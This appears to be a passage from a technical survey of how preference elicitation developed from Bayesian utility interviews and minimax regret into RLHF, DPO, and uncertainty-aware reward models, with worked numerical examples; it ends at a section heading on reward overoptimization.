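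If a demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, a system that works out what they were trying to do can outperform them. In 100 runs on random MDPs and mazes, policies based on Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's simpler method consistently outperformed the demonstrator, as measured by the demonstrator's own reward. Policies from three earlier methods, including Ng and Russell's and Ramachandran and Amir's, did not outperform the demonstrator on average. But the demonstrator followed exactly the kind of response model Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's method assumed, an advantage the method might not have with people.

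Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis left out one part of preference elicitation, choosing the questions. Their system learns from whatever the demonstrator does. If the robot's battery never runs low, we learn nothing about how the robot would weigh a rescue against a lost chance to search.

### Choosing without a prior

All these Bayesian methods need a prior over utility or reward functions. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (2006), Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues argued that a reasonable prior for a wide range of users is often hard to construct and compute with, while upper and lower bounds on utilities are easier to obtain. They proposed choosing by minimax regret, which uses only the bounds.

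The regret of an option is how much utility we lose by choosing it instead of the best option. For each option, we find the largest regret that any possible utility function could cause, and we choose the option for which this is smallest. In the earlier example, one treatment has a known utility of 0.6 and the other has a utility somewhere between 0 and 1. The first could be worse than the second by at most 0.4, and the second could be worse than the first by up to 0.6, so we choose the first. If we ask whether the second treatment's utility is above 0.5 and the answer is yes, the maximum regret of choosing the second falls to 0.1.

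Minimax regret is less pessimistic than maximin, which chooses the option with the best worst-case utility. If the first treatment had a known utility of 0.1, maximin would still recommend it, because the second might be worth 0. Minimax regret would favour the second treatment, because choosing the first could mean giving up as much as 0.9 to avoid a possible loss of 0.1.

Boutilier and colleagues report that some companies using automated procurement systems objected to recommendations that were good only on average, and wanted a guarantee about how much money they might be missing out on. Maximum regret provides that guarantee. It is also an upper limit on the expected loss under any prior that fits the bounds.

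The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change its recommendation, even if it doesn't recommend the new option.

| Option | Utility under the first function | Utility under the second function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 |

If only A and B are available, their maximum regrets are 0.2 and 0.3, so we choose A. Adding C increases the regret of both under the second function. The maximum regrets are now 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for C, so we switch to B. Averaging over a prior can't produce this reversal, because the expected utilities of A and B don't depend on whether C is available.

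Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the complaint that the criterion is too cautious. They answer the complaint by arguing that a few well-chosen questions usually bring the maximum regret close to zero. If they are right, the choice of criterion affects which questions are asked more than it affects the final decision.

### Asking about rewards

Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), applied this approach to sequential decisions. They gave three reasons why people find it hard to state a reward function: people struggle to put precise numbers on the strength of their preferences, they would have to do so for every state and action, and they may confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value. The method mainly addresses the first difficulty, by finding good policies from imprecise rewards.

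Let *r* be the list of rewards, one for each action in each state, and let *f* be a policy's list of discounted visit counts. The policy's value is r · f, which means multiplying each reward by its count and adding up the results, as we did for the robot. Minimax regret then has three stages:

Regret(f, r) = max over policies g of (r · g) − r · f

MaxRegret(f) = max over possible rewards r of Regret(f, r)

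MinimaxRegret = min over policies f of MaxRegret(f)

We can think of this as a game in which we choose a policy and an adversary chooses the reward function, within the known bounds, that maximises our regret. The adversary has to use the same reward function throughout. The usual method of solving an MDP one step at a time doesn't work here, because it would give the adversary too much power by letting it choose a new reward function at each step.

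Regan and Boutilier's algorithm starts with a small set of the adversary's possible replies and finds the policy with the lowest maximum regret against them. It then looks for the adversary's most damaging reply to that policy. If that reply causes more regret than the replies already in the set, the algorithm adds it and solves the problem again. Otherwise the policy is optimal. The exact calculation was practical only for small MDPs, but a faster approximation had an average error well below 10 per cent.

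The system asks bound queries, such as "is the reward for this action in this state at least *b*?" The threshold *b* is halfway between the current bounds, so either answer halves the range. A designer can turn each query into a standard gamble.

The simplest way to choose a reward to ask about is to pick the one with the widest range. Regan and Boutilier's preferred rule multiplies the range by the number of times that the current policy, or the adversary's policy, takes the rewarded action in the relevant state. If we count only the cautious robot's own policy, a range of 1 in the reward for searching on a high battery scores 9.17, because the robot does this so often. A range of 5 in the reward for recharging scores only 4.1. Under this rule, the next question is therefore about searching, even though the reward for recharging is much less certain.

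The researchers tested the rules on 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states and 5 actions, giving 50 unknown rewards. With the preferred rule, regret fell to zero in fewer than 100 queries on average, or fewer than two per reward. The system usually found a nearly optimal policy in fewer than 50 queries and used the rest to prove that the policy was good. At the end, 67.8 per cent of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, measured by the total width of their ranges. Always asking about the reward with the widest range reduced the uncertainty to 15.6 per cent but reduced regret more slowly. With the preferred rule, the system asked no questions about most state-action pairs and up to eight about a few important ones.

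The second test involved sharing three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changed. It had 90 states and 10 actions, or 900 state-action pairs. Regret was almost zero after 200 queries, and the system had asked about only 12 per cent of the pairs. With policies and queries based on maximin, it asked about 68 per cent. In this kind of task, a server has to run a simulation that takes a lot of computation to answer each query, so keeping the number of queries small is useful.

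These results are strong evidence that a system can find the best policy while knowing little about most of the rewards, but weaker evidence that people could use the method. The answers came from the true rewards without any errors, and 100 standard gambles would be a very long interview. Chajewska, Koller and Parr's interviews were far shorter, but their method used a prior from other patients and allowed a small expected loss instead of requiring a guarantee.

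For future work, Regan and Boutilier also proposed asking people to compare whole policies, or trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Since a full trajectory may contain a lot of irrelevant detail, they suggested showing summaries that count the events that matter. For the can-collecting robot, a person might compare twelve cans and one rescue with nine cans and no rescues.

### Comparing what the machine does

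Other researchers were already working on comparisons of behaviour, in a field that became known as preference-based reinforcement learning. In 2011 Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues trained policies on rankings of actions in each state. The rankings came from a known reward function rather than a person. The same year, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published a method that used an expert's preferences. The expert compared summaries of how often policies visited different states, so each demonstration had to be long enough to estimate those frequencies reasonably well.

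Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012) used much shorter demonstrations. An expert sees two short trajectories from the same starting state and says which is better.

The unknown in their model is a target policy, the way the expert would like the machine to act, rather than a reward function. To predict an answer, the system compares each trajectory with what the target policy would have done from the same starting state. Let d(A) be the expected distance between trajectory A and the target's trajectory, added up over the states and actions at each step. Then

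P(expert prefers A) = Φ( (d(B) − d(A)) / σ )

If A differs from the target by 1 and B by 2.5, and σ is 1, the expert chooses A 93 per cent of the time. When the two are almost equally close to the target, the expert's choice is almost random.

The prior is a Gaussian distribution over the policy's parameters, which numbered between 12 and 100 in the experiments. The posterior has no simple expression, so the system samples policies from it with Hybrid Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to find probable regions quickly. The system then follows the most probable policy in the sample.

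The samples also help to choose the questions. Wilson and colleagues tried two rules.

- **Query by disagreement.** The system draws two policies from the posterior and runs them from a possible starting state. If their trajectories are different enough, it shows them to the expert. Otherwise it tries another state.
- **Expected belief change.** The system generates a set of possible questions and estimates how much each answer would change the posterior. It asks the question with the largest expected change. This takes about ten times as much computing.

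The four tasks were standard simulated problems: swinging a jointed robot into a handstand, driving a weak car out of a valley, balancing a pole on a cart and balancing a bicycle. The trajectories usually lasted only ten steps, though the bicycle task used 300, or a few seconds of riding. The system learned the target policy in every task, even from random questions.

Choosing the questions carefully made a large difference in two of the tasks. The car task needed more than 500 random questions to match 50 chosen by expected belief change, because many policies made the car move in almost the same way and random questions often compared such policies. The same thing happened with the pole. For the handstand, 25 random questions were enough, so there was little to improve. The bicycle task also showed little benefit, probably because the starting positions made bad policies easy to recognise.

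In the experiments, a program that knew a good policy answered the questions instead of a person, using the same response model that the system used to interpret the answers. The results show that the inference works if the response model is correct, but not whether a person judges behaviour by its distance from a target. Suppose a robot can go round a table on either side and the expert's target policy goes left. A clumsy route on the left might be closer to the target than a smooth one on the right, and the model would then predict that the expert prefers the clumsy route. A reward function could give both sides equal credit and penalise only the clumsiness. It would also be easier to reuse if the robot or the room changed.

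Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, learned a reward function from comparisons of trajectories. Their system repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the reward function from all the comparisons so far.
2. Improve the policy under that reward, while limiting how far it moves from the previous policy.
3. Use the new policy to generate more trajectories.
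4. Ask for a comparison between a promising new trajectory and the best earlier one.

The reward is a weighted sum of state features, and the system learns a posterior distribution over the weights. In its response model, the likelihood of an answer depends much more on predicting the order of each pair correctly than on the size of the difference. With ten comparisons, predicting the right order contributes 0.9 to the likelihood, and the size of the difference can change it by at most 0.1.

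Wirth and colleagues used the posterior to estimate the reward but not to choose the questions. They suggested that the uncertainty could guide exploration, but their questions were about the trajectories estimated to be best. This is a sensible way to look for better behaviour, but it may miss questions that would reveal more about the reward. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a later, deep-learning version of this cycle, which became the basis of RLHF.

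### Influence and resemblance

The citations show a more complicated history than a single line of development. Regan and Boutilier provide the clearest link between utility elicitation and rewards for sequential decisions. They cite Chajewska, Koller and Parr, Boutilier's POMDP paper, and Ng and Russell. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis cite both Boutilier's POMDP paper and Chu and Ghahramani.

Ramachandran and Amir mention preference elicitation as a reason to recover rewards, but cite neither Chajewska and colleagues nor Boutilier's work on elicitation. They may have arrived at the result about average rewards independently, since it follows from expected values being linear. Chu and Ghahramani describe their response model as new and don't cite Thurstone, although their formula is the same as his.

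Wilson and colleagues say they borrowed their response model from Chu and Ghahramani, so the route from preferences between separate items to comparisons of trajectories is documented. They also cite earlier Bayesian work on choosing informative experiments, but they don't cite Regan and Boutilier, who had proposed trajectory comparisons three years earlier, or Chajewska and colleagues. Wirth and colleagues trace their method to Akrour's work and to Ng and Russell's inverse reinforcement learning.

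The evidence suggests that preference-based reinforcement learning took more from machine learning than from the Bayesian interviews with patients, although a missing citation, especially in a short conference paper, doesn't prove that researchers were unaware of earlier work. The connections weakened further in later work on language models. Lambert and colleagues found little mention of inverse reinforcement learning in the RLHF literature, even though learning a reward model is a closely related problem. They attribute this mainly to how engineers arrived at a version of RLHF that worked reliably.

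## What did RLHF keep from the Bayesian tradition, and what did it drop?

RLHF kept the type of question used in an earlier Bayesian method but dropped most of the Bayesian calculation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) say that their way of collecting feedback closely follows that of Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, who used comparisons of short trajectories. But Wilson and colleagues maintained a posterior over policies with at most 100 parameters and tested it on simulated answers, while Christiano and colleagues wanted to train deep neural networks on answers from real people with no expertise in the task.

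### Learning from short clips

A person watches two clips of the machine's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. They can also call a tie, which counts as half a vote for each clip, or say that they can't tell, and then the system discards the comparison. The rest of the cycle is much like Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann's, except that a neural network predicts the reward. The system also trains the network, improves the policy and asks for comparisons at the same time, which is another difference from their cycle.

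The network gives a reward to every step, and a clip's score is the sum of its steps' rewards. The Bradley-Terry model turns the two clips' scores into a probability P for the answer the person gave, and the training loss is −log P. If clip A scores 4 and clip B scores 2, the model gives A a probability of 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if they pick B. Minimising the total loss gives the maximum-likelihood reward function, the one that makes the observed answers most probable.

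People sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. With this adjustment, a wrong key press on a pair whose scores differ by 10 adds 3 to the loss instead of 10.

They also trained three reward networks, each on a different random resample of the answers, and averaged their outputs. This ensemble is a rough substitute for a posterior, because the outputs tend to differ where the answers leave the reward uncertain.

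The system also used the ensemble to choose questions. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, predicted the answer to each with all three networks, and kept the pairs whose predictions varied most. For example, it would favor a pair for which the networks put the chance of the person choosing the first clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 over a pair for which all three put it at 0.5, even though the two answers are equally hard to predict. The rule therefore avoids asking the person to compare a movement with itself, a useless question that volume removal scores highly.

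Like information gain, this rule does not account for whether an answer would change what the machine does. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation and said they would ideally choose questions by their value of information, but left that to future work.

### Did choosing the questions help?

In eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons per task gave results close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, human comparisons worked better than the game's own score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so the experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

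The method could also teach behaviour that nobody had written a reward for. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright, using 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

The researchers tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time. Replacing the disagreement rule with random questions improved performance in some tasks, so the part of the system closest to the older theory of asking good questions was not reliably useful. This is only weak evidence against choosing questions carefully in general, because three networks give a coarse measure of uncertainty and nobody tested choosing questions by their value of information.

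The timing of the queries mattered more. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward network learned only part of the goal, and the policy then shifted to behaviour that nobody had judged. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally repeated endlessly.

### From clips to replies

OpenAI developed the language-model pipeline over three papers. In the first, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose the best of four continuations of a text. They made the reward model by adding a final layer to the pretrained language model GPT-2 so that it output a single score, and trained it with Luce's formula for choices from a list.

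They then trained the policy on the reward model's score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the reply, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model that training started from. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to write a reply, the penalty is 2.3β. The average penalty over the policy's replies is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so developers call it a KL penalty.

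The penalty keeps the policy's replies varied, fluent and close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Ziegler and colleagues discovered the effect on fluency partly by accident, when a bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. Training then favoured the worst replies but still kept them close to natural language. The resulting model turned any opening into sexually explicit text, which labellers had been instructed to rate very low. The penalty kept the text coherent but could not correct the error in the reward.

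For simple changes of style, 5,000 comparisons were enough. People preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 86 per cent of the time for vivid description and 88 per cent for cheerfulness, and collecting 20,000 comparisons brought no clear improvement. Summarising was harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labellers may have checked for it as a shortcut to judging accuracy.

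Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting answers as the policy changed, which helped with summaries but not with style. It also made the software much more complicated, and by the time they identified a careless labeller, that person's answers might already have gone into training. They recommended collecting answers in large batches instead, and noted that existing active learning methods, in which a system chooses its own training questions, could select each batch.

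In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) adopted the practice of collecting comparisons in batches. They paired summaries from several sources, including the current policy, earlier models and the people who wrote the posts, and collected 64,832 comparisons. They worked closely with the labellers, who eventually agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

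Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. The training had three steps:

1. **Demonstrations.** GPT-3 learned to imitate good replies, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Comparisons.** Labellers ranked between four and nine replies to each of up to 33,000 prompts, and a single reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from the rankings.
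3. **Reinforcement learning.** The policy learned to score well on another 31,000 prompts, with a KL penalty for drifting from the model produced by the first step.

A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs, but they are not independent evidence, because if a labeller puts A above B and B above C, their preference for A over C follows. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate answers, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each ranking together.

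Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's replies to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the largest GPT-3.

Developers have since added many stages to this recipe. Lambert reports that Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs, and that several recent models come from multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which developers train a separate specialist for each kind of task, then train one student model on its own replies, using the specialists' predictions as a guide. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, while Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each used more than ten. Not every laboratory does this, and human comparisons are now one of several sources of training signal. But the usual reward model that Lambert describes is still a language model with a single output, trained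 by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model.

### The two traditions side by side

The table compares Chajewska, Koller and Parr's interviews about prenatal testing with the two main stages in the development of RLHF.

| | Prenatal testing interviews (2000) | Christiano and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown quantity | One patient's utilities | The reward function for one task | A score for any reply to any prompt |
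| Prior | Learned from earlier patients | Not explicit; a penalty on large weights | Not explicit; a pretrained network as the starting point |
| Response model | Answers are always correct | Bradley-Terry, with 10 per cent random answers | Bradley-Terry |
| Estimate | Full posterior | Average of three networks | One network |
| Choice of questions | Highest value of information | Most disagreement among the networks | Replies sampled from the models |
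| Decision rule | Highest expected utility | Highest predicted reward | Highest predicted reward, minus a KL penalty |
| Stopping rule | Expected loss below a threshold | Fixed number of labels | Fixed dataset |
| Separate model for each person? | Yes | No | No |

The response model is the part of the Bayesian tradition that RLHF kept. It came from psychology and later Bayesian work, as Chajewska and colleagues had treated every answer as correct. RLHF is more realistic because it allows for people making mistakes.

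RLHF kept the prior, but only implicitly. Christiano and colleagues penalised the squares of the network's weights, which has the same effect as a Gaussian prior centred on zero. They adjusted the penalty so that the loss on held-out answers was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Starting from a pretrained language model also builds in a great deal of knowledge about text, but nobody can tell directly how probable that knowledge makes a particular reward function.

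The last column lacks the explicit posterior, and therefore also lacks the value of information and the stopping rule, which depend on it. Without probabilities for the possible rewards, we can't calculate how much another answer is expected to help or how much we stand to lose by stopping.

### What a single estimate leaves out

Suppose we want to know the gap *g* between the rewards of two replies, A and B, and one person has chosen A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this answer is

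σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^−g)

This keeps rising as *g* increases, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. We would conclude from a single answer that nobody could ever prefer B.

Now suppose we start with a standard normal prior, which makes small gaps more likely than large ones. The most probable value of *g* maximises log σ(g) − g²/2. At the maximum, the slope is zero:

1 − σ(g) = g

The solution is about 0.40, which predicts that people will choose A 60 per cent of the time. The full posterior also gives about a one in three chance that B has the higher reward, which is a good reason to ask another person.

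With more answers, the two estimates move closer together.

| Answers in favour of A | Maximum-likelihood gap | Most probable gap with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | Infinite | 0.40 |
| 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 1.24 |
| 90 of 100 | 2.20 | 1.99 |

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the same for 9 out of 10 as for 90 out of 100, although the second is much stronger evidence. A system that stores only the estimate loses this difference.

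In practice, reward models don't give infinite scores, because a network has to fit many comparisons with the same weights and developers stop training early. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, made only one training pass through their data. Both constraints keep the scores moderate, but they don't show which scores are well supported by evidence and which are guesses.

### Why the rest disappeared

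Researchers still knew that questions could be chosen carefully. The survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) cited Chajewska, Koller and Parr alongside methods for asking a teacher about rewards. Christiano and colleagues named the value of information as the ideal basis for choosing questions, and Ziegler and colleagues listed ways to choose a batch of them. The papers suggest several reasons why these ideas remained future work.

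The first is cost. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an agent on one Atari game took about $25 of computing and $36 of labelling at the US minimum wage. Choosing questions well enough to halve the number of answers would have saved $18 a run, and extra computing could easily have used up that saving. They concluded that reducing labelling further was already bringing diminishing returns.

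The scale of the networks makes the value of information harder to calculate too. In prenatal testing, finding the best decision after each possible answer meant solving a small decision tree again. For a language model, it would mean retraining the reward model and then the policy. With 1,000 candidate questions and two possible answers to each, choosing one question would take 2,000 training runs. Approximations that need less compute replace the value of information with another measure, such as disagreement.

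Working in batches removes much of the benefit of adapting to each answer. If the labellers receive thousands of comparisons at once, the first answer can't influence the second question, though a system could still choose a varied and informative batch.

Pretraining also made it less harmful to choose questions carelessly. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) points out that fitting a full reward function before reinforcement learning begins requires data that already cover good behaviour. Collecting such data from scratch can be as hard as solving the original task. A robot that starts with random movements may never produce a good clip for anyone to compare. A language model that has already learned from demonstrations writes plenty of decent replies, so comparisons between its samples are informative without any special selection.

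Wang and colleagues show that RLHF doesn't mathematically have to drop the uncertainty. Their method keeps a set of reward functions that fit people's answers. When the learning algorithm needs a reward for a new trajectory, the method checks whether these candidates roughly agree. If they do, it uses one of their values. If not, it asks people to compare the trajectory with a fixed reference and discards the candidates that no longer fit. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of trajectories the algorithm tries.

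The guarantee can still require a very large number of answers. That number grows with 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the response curve over the range of possible reward differences. In the Bradley-Terry model, this factor is about 26 if rewards differ by at most 1, but about 22,600 if they can differ by up to 5. When one option is much better, almost everyone chooses it, so the answers give little information about how much better it is.

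The Bayesian approach is also still used in robotics, where a reward is often a weighted sum of a few features. *CRED* (2026) updates a posterior over the weights after every comparison and chooses questions by information gain. It also designs the environment where the robot moves, because the movements available in a fixed environment may not reveal the differences that matter. Ellis and colleagues also keep a posterior, and note that demonstrations or other knowledge could supply the prior. Sampling from a posterior is easy with a dozen weights, but much harder with the 6 billion in InstructGPT's reward model.

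### Where did the reward go?

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023) drops the separate reward model as well. It starts from the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF and uses a formula for the policy that maximises this objective to train the language model directly on the comparisons.

For a given prompt *x*, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = average over replies y from π of [ r(x, y) − β log ( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

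Define a new policy by taking the reference model's probabilities, multiplying each by e^(r/β), and rescaling so that they add up to 1:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the total before rescaling. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

r(x, y) = β log ( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

If we substitute this into the objective, the reference model cancels and we get

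J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π*. Ziegler and colleagues had already used this formula to estimate how close their trained policies came to the optimum.

DPO uses the formula in the other direction. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt. When we subtract one reward from the other, the awkward term β log Z(x) disappears:

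P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log [π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)] )

The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the reply the person preferred. Developers can minimise it with ordinary supervised training, without using a reward network or generating new replies along the way.

The reward is now in the ratio between the new model's probabilities and the old one's. Suppose the reference model gives a polite reply to some request 20 per cent of the time and a blunt one 80 per cent of the time. The polite reply's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The odds of a polite reply were 1 to 4, and we multiply them by e^(1/0.5), or about 7.4, to get 1.85 to 1. The best policy is therefore polite 65 per cent of the time. If we know only the two sets of probabilities, we can recover the reward gap:

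0.5 × [ log(0.65/0.20) − log(0.35/0.80) ] ≈ 1

DPO still makes a point estimate. Suppose a person compares a polite reply with a blunt one once and chooses the polite one. Whatever the value of β, the loss keeps falling as the probability of the blunt reply approaches zero. The equation that links β to a moderate change in behaviour assumes a finite reward gap, which can't be inferred from a single comparison. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. That is true of the derivation, but the constraint doesn't keep the probability away from zero in this case, so developers have to rely on other comparisons or on stopping training early.

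*Direct Preference Optimization* reported results as good as or better than those of existing RLHF algorithms, with almost no tuning. It left open how well the method would generalise to unfamiliar prompts compared with an explicit reward model. Lambert recounts that no influential model used DPO until a few months later, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. DPO then dominated openly published recipes through 2024. Reinforcement learning has since regained ground, and Lambert judges that it generally helps models more than DPO does, though researchers don't fully understand why.

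### Another meaning of "Bayesian"

Like Bayes' rule, the formula for π* multiplies a starting probability by a weight and then rescales the result. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that Bayesian inference is the best way to understand the whole procedure. The reference model is the prior over replies. The evidence is an imaginary observation that the reply is optimal, and its likelihood is proportional to e^(r/β). The posterior is π*, which reinforcement learning approximates by minimising KL(π ‖ π*), a standard technique called variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole sequence of states.

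On this reading, β controls how much to trust the reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a strong penalty gives a modest update, while no penalty treats the reward as certain. It adds that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has drifted a given distance. In the experiments it cites, the penalty raised the reward model's score at the same distance but did not improve true quality.

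This is inference about what to write, whereas Chajewska and colleagues inferred what a person wants. In the example of the polite and blunt replies, the model will be blunt 35 per cent of the time. That figure isn't the probability that people prefer bluntness, because the calculation took the reward gap of 1 as given.

We could combine the two kinds of inference by putting a posterior over the reward gap. The KL-penalised objective is linear in the reward, so the best policy depends only on the mean, just as the best prenatal test depended only on the mean utilities. A gap that is certainly 1 and a gap that is equally likely to be 3 or −1 both lead to a model that is polite 65 per cent of the time. In the second case there is a 50 per cent chance that people prefer the blunt reply, so asking them would be worthwhile. Korbak and colleagues' posterior is the same in both cases, so a developer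 can't use it to decide when to ask.

The KL penalty limits the damage from errors in the reward model by keeping the policy near familiar text. But it penalizes all departures of a given size equally, whether the reward model was trained on thousands of similar comparisons or none.

### Should preferences go into the model at all?

Chajewska, Koller and Parr kept facts and preferences apart. The chance of Down's syndrome at a given maternal age came from medical data, the utilities came from the woman, and the program combined them only to make a recommendation. If her preferences changed, the medical probabilities stayed the same. RLHF dropped this separation and puts both into the weights of one network.

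Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, studies when it is better to keep them apart. The main results concern a system that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose that failing to treat a sick patient costs 9 and treating a healthy one costs 1. A doctor who knows the probability of illness should treat when it is at least

1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1

The alternative is to weight errors on sick patients nine times as heavily during training, and then treat whenever the system's output is at least 0.5. If the system's information is fixed, both approaches select the same patients for treatment, because the weighting turns a true probability of 0.1 into an output of 0.5.

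But the training objective also influences what the system learns. Suppose half the patients have a 5 per cent chance of being ill and the other half a 35 per cent chance. If the system can distinguish the groups, the doctor can treat only the second, for an average loss of 0.55 per patient. If weighted training and the usual limits on complexity make the system merge the groups, it gives every patient a 20 per cent chance. The doctor then treats them all, for an average loss of 0.80, and adjusting the threshold afterwards can't separate the groups.

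Gans calls this loss a capability tax. It occurs when building in preferences reduces the benefit that training gives for learning finer distinctions. Under that condition, Gans proves that training for accurate probabilities and applying preferences afterwards is at least as good as building them in, for every decision problem in which people maximise expected utility. Some common ways of weighting errors can violate the condition, and the system might then learn more rather than less.

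The result also assumes that people can use the probabilities properly. If working out the right threshold takes too much effort, it may be better to build the preferences in.

Gans's analysis of RLHF starts from the same reweighting by an exponential of the reward as the formula for π*. This reweighting improves the replies if the goal is stable and the reward model measures it well. If people's goals vary or may change, concentrating the model on one fixed reward makes it less useful for other goals. It also amplifies any error in the reward.

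This is a better argument for keeping options open than for abandoning RLHF. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter wants a good letter, and has no practical way to apply their utility function to a raw language model. The exception for people who can't easily apply their preferences therefore covers most of RLHF's users. A developer could still preserve some flexibility by keeping the original model, generating several replies, and using a replaceable reward model to pick one. Each reply would take more computing, but if preferences changed, the developer would need a new reward model instead of a new language model.

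## Does giving reward models a measure of uncertainty improve results?

Several groups have tried to approximate the posterior that RLHF dropped, so that a reward model gives a measure of uncertainty with each score. When a larger reward model stands in for the human judge, adding this measure usually reduces one well-known kind of failure. The evidence that it reduces the need for human labelling is mixed, and very few experiments have used people to judge the final results.

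### What a posterior is for

Developers who train a policy once and collect no further preference data need only the posterior mean of the reward, because the KL-penalised objective is linear in the reward. The same is true if they cap the KL divergence instead of penalising it. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies this capped version.

But an ordinary reward model doesn't supply the posterior mean. Its scores are closer to a maximum-likelihood estimate, and the difference can change which reply wins. Suppose that true rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the reward model's score is the true reward plus an independent error with variance *v*. If both are normally distributed, a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reduces to

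E(true reward | score s) = s / (1 + v)

If rewards have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, a familiar reply that scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected reward of 1.6. An unfamiliar reply that scores 3 with an error variance of 4 has an expected reward of 0.6. We should therefore choose the familiar reply even if we don't mind risk. If both replies had the same error variance, adjusting for error would shrink their scores but keep their order.

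The spread of the posterior, as opposed to its mean, matters for other decisions. The value of asking for another comparison and the expected loss from stopping now both depend on it. A system could also use it to decide when to hand a choice to a person.

Many researchers also use the spread to be cautious, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the mean. This departs from maximizing expected utility. Suppose reply A is certainly worth 1, while B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 3. B has the higher mean, 1.5, but its variance is 2.25. If we subtract half the variance, B's score falls to 0.375 and we choose A, which is worth 0.5 less on average.

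Penalizing uncertainty would be a mistake with utilities from standard gambles, because they already include the person's attitude to risk and the penalty would count it twice. The objection is weaker for Bradley-Terry rewards, which measure how consistently people choose, not what risks they would take. But with these rewards, we can't determine from the person's answers how large the penalty should be.

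A better defence of caution is that the estimated posterior is unreliable, especially for the strange replies that an optimiser finds. Some theory supports this. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues, who showed that a policy trained on the maximum-likelihood reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, if the comparisons cover the right kinds of reply.

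### When the score rises and quality falls

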